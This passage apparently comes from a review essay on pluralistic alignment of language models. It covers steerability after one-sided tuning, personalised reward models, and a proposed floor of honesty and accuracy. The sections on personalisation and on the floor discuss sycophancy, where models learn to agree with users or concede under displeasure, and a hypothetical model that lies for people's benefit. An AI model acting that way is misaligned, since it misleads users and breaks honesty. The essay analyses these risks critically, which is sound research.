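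A language model generated the perspectives in Fu and colleagues' data, and people then reviewed them. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the result may lean towards the values of majority groups. A model trained this way could learn to present the range of views another model generated as the full range of human opinion.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues' use of votes is easier to defend, since participants themselves determined which views were distinct. But someone still has to choose the voters and how large a group must be to count. A minimum of 10% support would remove the mixed position on gun control, and a sample from another country might produce different groups. Wu and Bodhwani found only four studies of Overton pluralism that met their criteria. All four used a whole population as the reference, and none checked coverage separately for particular countries or social groups.

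### Whether tuned models can still change sides

A user who dislikes the default answer, or the standard survey of views, can ask for an answer from a particular point of view. Dierking and colleagues tested whether training a model towards one view damages its ability to adopt another. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday dilemmas with two possible actions each. One dilemma is whether to plan a trip in detail or keep the itinerary flexible. The dilemmas cover six dimensions of cultural difference proposed by the psychologist Geert Hofstede, such as individualism versus collectivism and indulgence versus restraint.

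For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of each model towards each side, which made twelve runs per model. They trained GPT-4.1 mini with SFT and DPO, Llama-3.1 with SFT and RLHF, and Gemma-4 with SFT. Two of the test topics, work and family, were absent from training.

The researchers measured three things. The default is the action the model picks when the prompt names no point of view. A question counts as steerable if the model picks the right action for each side when told to answer from that side. It counts as recognised if the model can say which action expresses each side. The table gives the averages for Llama-3.1. The last column shows the results after they trained the one-sided models further, using only recognition questions.

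| Measure | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows either side when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides' answers | 76% | 11% | 94% |

(The starting default is 50% by construction, because the average covers runs in both directions.)

The loss was about as large on work and family as on the topics used in training. RLHF and DPO also reduced steerability, and did so faster with a weaker KL penalty. With DPO, steerability and recognition fell below 25% at $\beta = 0.05$ but stayed above 80% at $\beta = 2$, in the notation used here. The default moved almost completely to the trained side in both cases. A model can therefore have a one-sided default and still be able to change sides, but optimising hard for that default can take this ability away.

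Dierking and colleagues also tested how much a minority of dissenting labels would keep the model's default answers from becoming uniform. For some RLHF runs, they reversed the preference label on a quarter of the training questions. Under the weakest penalty, the model still picked the majority's side by default on 93% of questions, compared with 92% when the labels were unanimous. Reversing 45% of the labels lowered the figure to 70%. The reward model was trained on only one label per question, and with a 75–25 split it learned to score the majority's side higher on almost every question. This is direct evidence that a pooled score can turn a clear majority into a near-uniform default.

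The recognition result may not mean that the models lost their knowledge of the other side's views. Random guessing would recognise both sides on 25% of the questions, but the trained Llama did so on only 11%. It seems to have picked the trained side's action whatever the question asked, which suggests an overlearned response more than lost knowledge. Free-form answers also suggest this. When the models had to argue for the opposing side in their own words, a judge model's average rating fell from 6.28 to 5.12 on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral, so their answers still favoured the requested side, but less strongly. A user who asks an assistant to argue for a position would therefore lose less than the multiple-choice figures suggest.

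The quick recovery also fits this reading, because the recognition training restored the ability to adopt a view even though it included no instructions to do so. Dierking and colleagues caution that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so the improvement may partly be transfer between similar tasks. They also repeated the experiment with Pew survey questions on which two groups, such as very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans, disagree. One-sided training reduced steerability on the political questions in this set from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%, so losing recognition can't be the whole explanation. Recognition training still raised steerability on these questions to 66%.

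These experiments don't show how steerable commercial assistants are, because Dierking and colleagues deliberately trained each model towards one side of a single value, whereas developers combine many goals. Each setting also had only one run, and some of the trained models put little probability on either answer letter, which makes the multiple-choice scores less reliable. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) does provide some evidence from ordinary training. It found, across three model families, that current methods can reduce how well a model adapts to information in the prompt.

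It is therefore only partly true that users can always ask for something else. Tuning can weaken a model's ability to answer from another point of view, but developers can measure the loss and apparently repair much of it with little effort. The bigger limit may be what users think to ask for. Someone who has never heard the case for keeping cars in the city centre won't think to request it, and most people who want a metaphor about time won't ask for one without rivers.

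### Learning what each user wants

Personalisation removes the need to ask, because the system infers what each user prefers. Fitting a separate reward model for each person would take far more comparisons than anyone is likely to supply. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) describes a way round this called LoRe, which Bose and others introduced in 2025. It assumes that people's tastes differ along a few shared directions:

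$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^{\top} V w_u$$

Here $e(x,y)$ is a list of numbers that an existing reward model computes for an answer. The columns of $V$ are the shared directions, learned from many users' choices, and $w_u$ contains user $u$'s weight on each direction. Suppose one direction runs from casual to formal, and a formal answer is one point further along it than a casual one. A user with a weight of 1 would choose the formal answer 73% of the time, and a user with a weight of −1 would choose it 27% of the time. With eight directions, the system has to estimate only eight numbers for each new user. A handful of choices can still give only a rough estimate, because each choice shows only which of two answers the user liked better.

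Many people never compare answers but leave other evidence of their preferences. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) presents a ranking model that needs no labelled comparisons from the user. On three recommendation datasets, it did about as well as the best of the methods that learn from such comparisons, measured by word overlap with reference texts. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) lists further options. The simplest to build is to put a user's stated preferences and past interactions in the prompt, but this works only if the model is steerable.

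Personalisation can do much more for a minority than the proportional methods can. Suppose again that 80% of people prefer answer A and 20% prefer answer B, and that the system guesses each person's preference correctly 90% of the time. Then 90% of each group get the answer they prefer. With a proportional model, only 20% of B's supporters get B, and with a model that always gives A, none do. If the guesses were right less than 80% of the time, fewer people overall would get the answer they prefer than if the model always gave A, though more of B's supporters would.

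Training on a personal score for each user restores variety between users, but not necessarily within one user's answers. If training maximises the personal score as hard as it now maximises the pooled one, each person will keep getting their single favourite kind of answer, and two people with similar preferences will get the same answer.

Researchers disagree over whether personalisation counts as pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as a kind of steerable pluralism, since the model adopts a particular user's values. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish the two, because predicting what one person likes doesn't show that a system represents disagreement among people. The distinction matters most on contested questions. For example, supporters and opponents of compulsory voting could rate a personalised assistant equally highly even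 if it never told either group what the other thinks.

The main risk of personalisation is sycophancy. If users tend to prefer answers that agree with them, a system that learns from their choices will learn to agree, even when nobody states an opinion in the prompt. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three practices for individual conversations. The model should present a contested view as one of several, point out when the user's view conflicts with other reasonable ones, and change its position only in response to reasons, not insistence or displeasure. These practices would limit the harm, but the usual training signal works against them because annoyed users often give the best rating to an answer that concedes.

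A developer could also limit what the system personalises. Learning that someone likes short answers or vegetarian recipes carries little danger of this kind. On contested questions, the system could adapt its examples and level of detail to the user but still cover the main opposing views.

### A floor that preferences cannot override

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that some standards should hold regardless of what users or populations prefer. They want training to aim for competence (answers that solve the user's problem), with factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as limits on how a model may pursue it. They argue that honesty has to be a limit rather than one goal among several, because a model rewarded only for good outcomes could learn to lie for people's benefit. For example, it might overstate a treatment's chances of success so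 that a patient keeps taking it.

They argue partly that people reward answers that feel right over correct ones, as sycophancy shows. They also point out that many widely held values conflict with developers' public commitments. For example, about 30% of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. In surveys in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt, about nine in ten people said that getting a job through personal connections was common. An assistant that adapted to local hiring practice would help people use such connections, and so help keep the practice going.

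Kazeev and Phan allow a great deal of variation above the floor. They want models to adapt their language, manners and assumptions about missing details, such as which country's law applies. They also favour adapting advice to the user and presenting a range of views on questions where reasonable people weigh things differently, as with individualism and collectivism. Dierking and colleagues' models lost their steerability on this kind of question, so even someone who accepts the floor should count that loss as damage.

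An obvious objection is that the floor is itself the product of one culture. Kazeev and Phan reply that each part of it is judged against something other than popular opinion: accuracy against the facts, competence against outcomes, honesty against what the model itself represents as true, and lawfulness against whether rules apply predictably to everyone. This reply is convincing for accuracy but weaker for competence, because someone has to decide which outcomes matter. They concede that people can legitimately disagree about this because their values differ.

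The floor may also exclude less than Kazeev and Phan want. They reject models that would adopt local majorities' views on gender roles, yet they say that such values have no external benchmark. Under their own test, differences over values with no external benchmark are legitimate if a model can accommodate either side accurately, competently, honestly and lawfully. An assistant could probably do that for many traditional views of gender roles. To exclude those views, they would need another principle, such as equal treatment, and would have to defend it as a moral commitment.

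They also consider the objection that only a democratic process can make such standards legitimate. They reply that majorities have often supported discrimination, and that training on pooled preferences isn't democratic anyway, because it reflects the preferences of whichever people were paid to annotate. They propose that developers publish the floor and the reasons for it, and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it.

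Pluralists mostly accept that there must be limits. In their roadmap, Sorensen and colleagues call for customisation within guardrails and say that developers may want to rule out some attributes, such as hate speech. But they worry that choosing the limits can be as subjective and arbitrary as choosing which views are reasonable. The two camps therefore disagree less about whether to have limits than about how much the limits should cover and who should set them. Kazeev and Phan set the limits first and allow variety within them, whereas Sorensen and colleagues start from variety and restrict it where necessary.

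Some of the remaining conflict disappears if the floor limits what a model asserts and helps with, but not which opinions it may describe. An assistant can accurately report that many parents believe in physical punishment, and explain their reasons, without recommending it. The conflict is harder to settle for steering, because a user who asks for parenting advice from that point of view wants the model to adopt the view.
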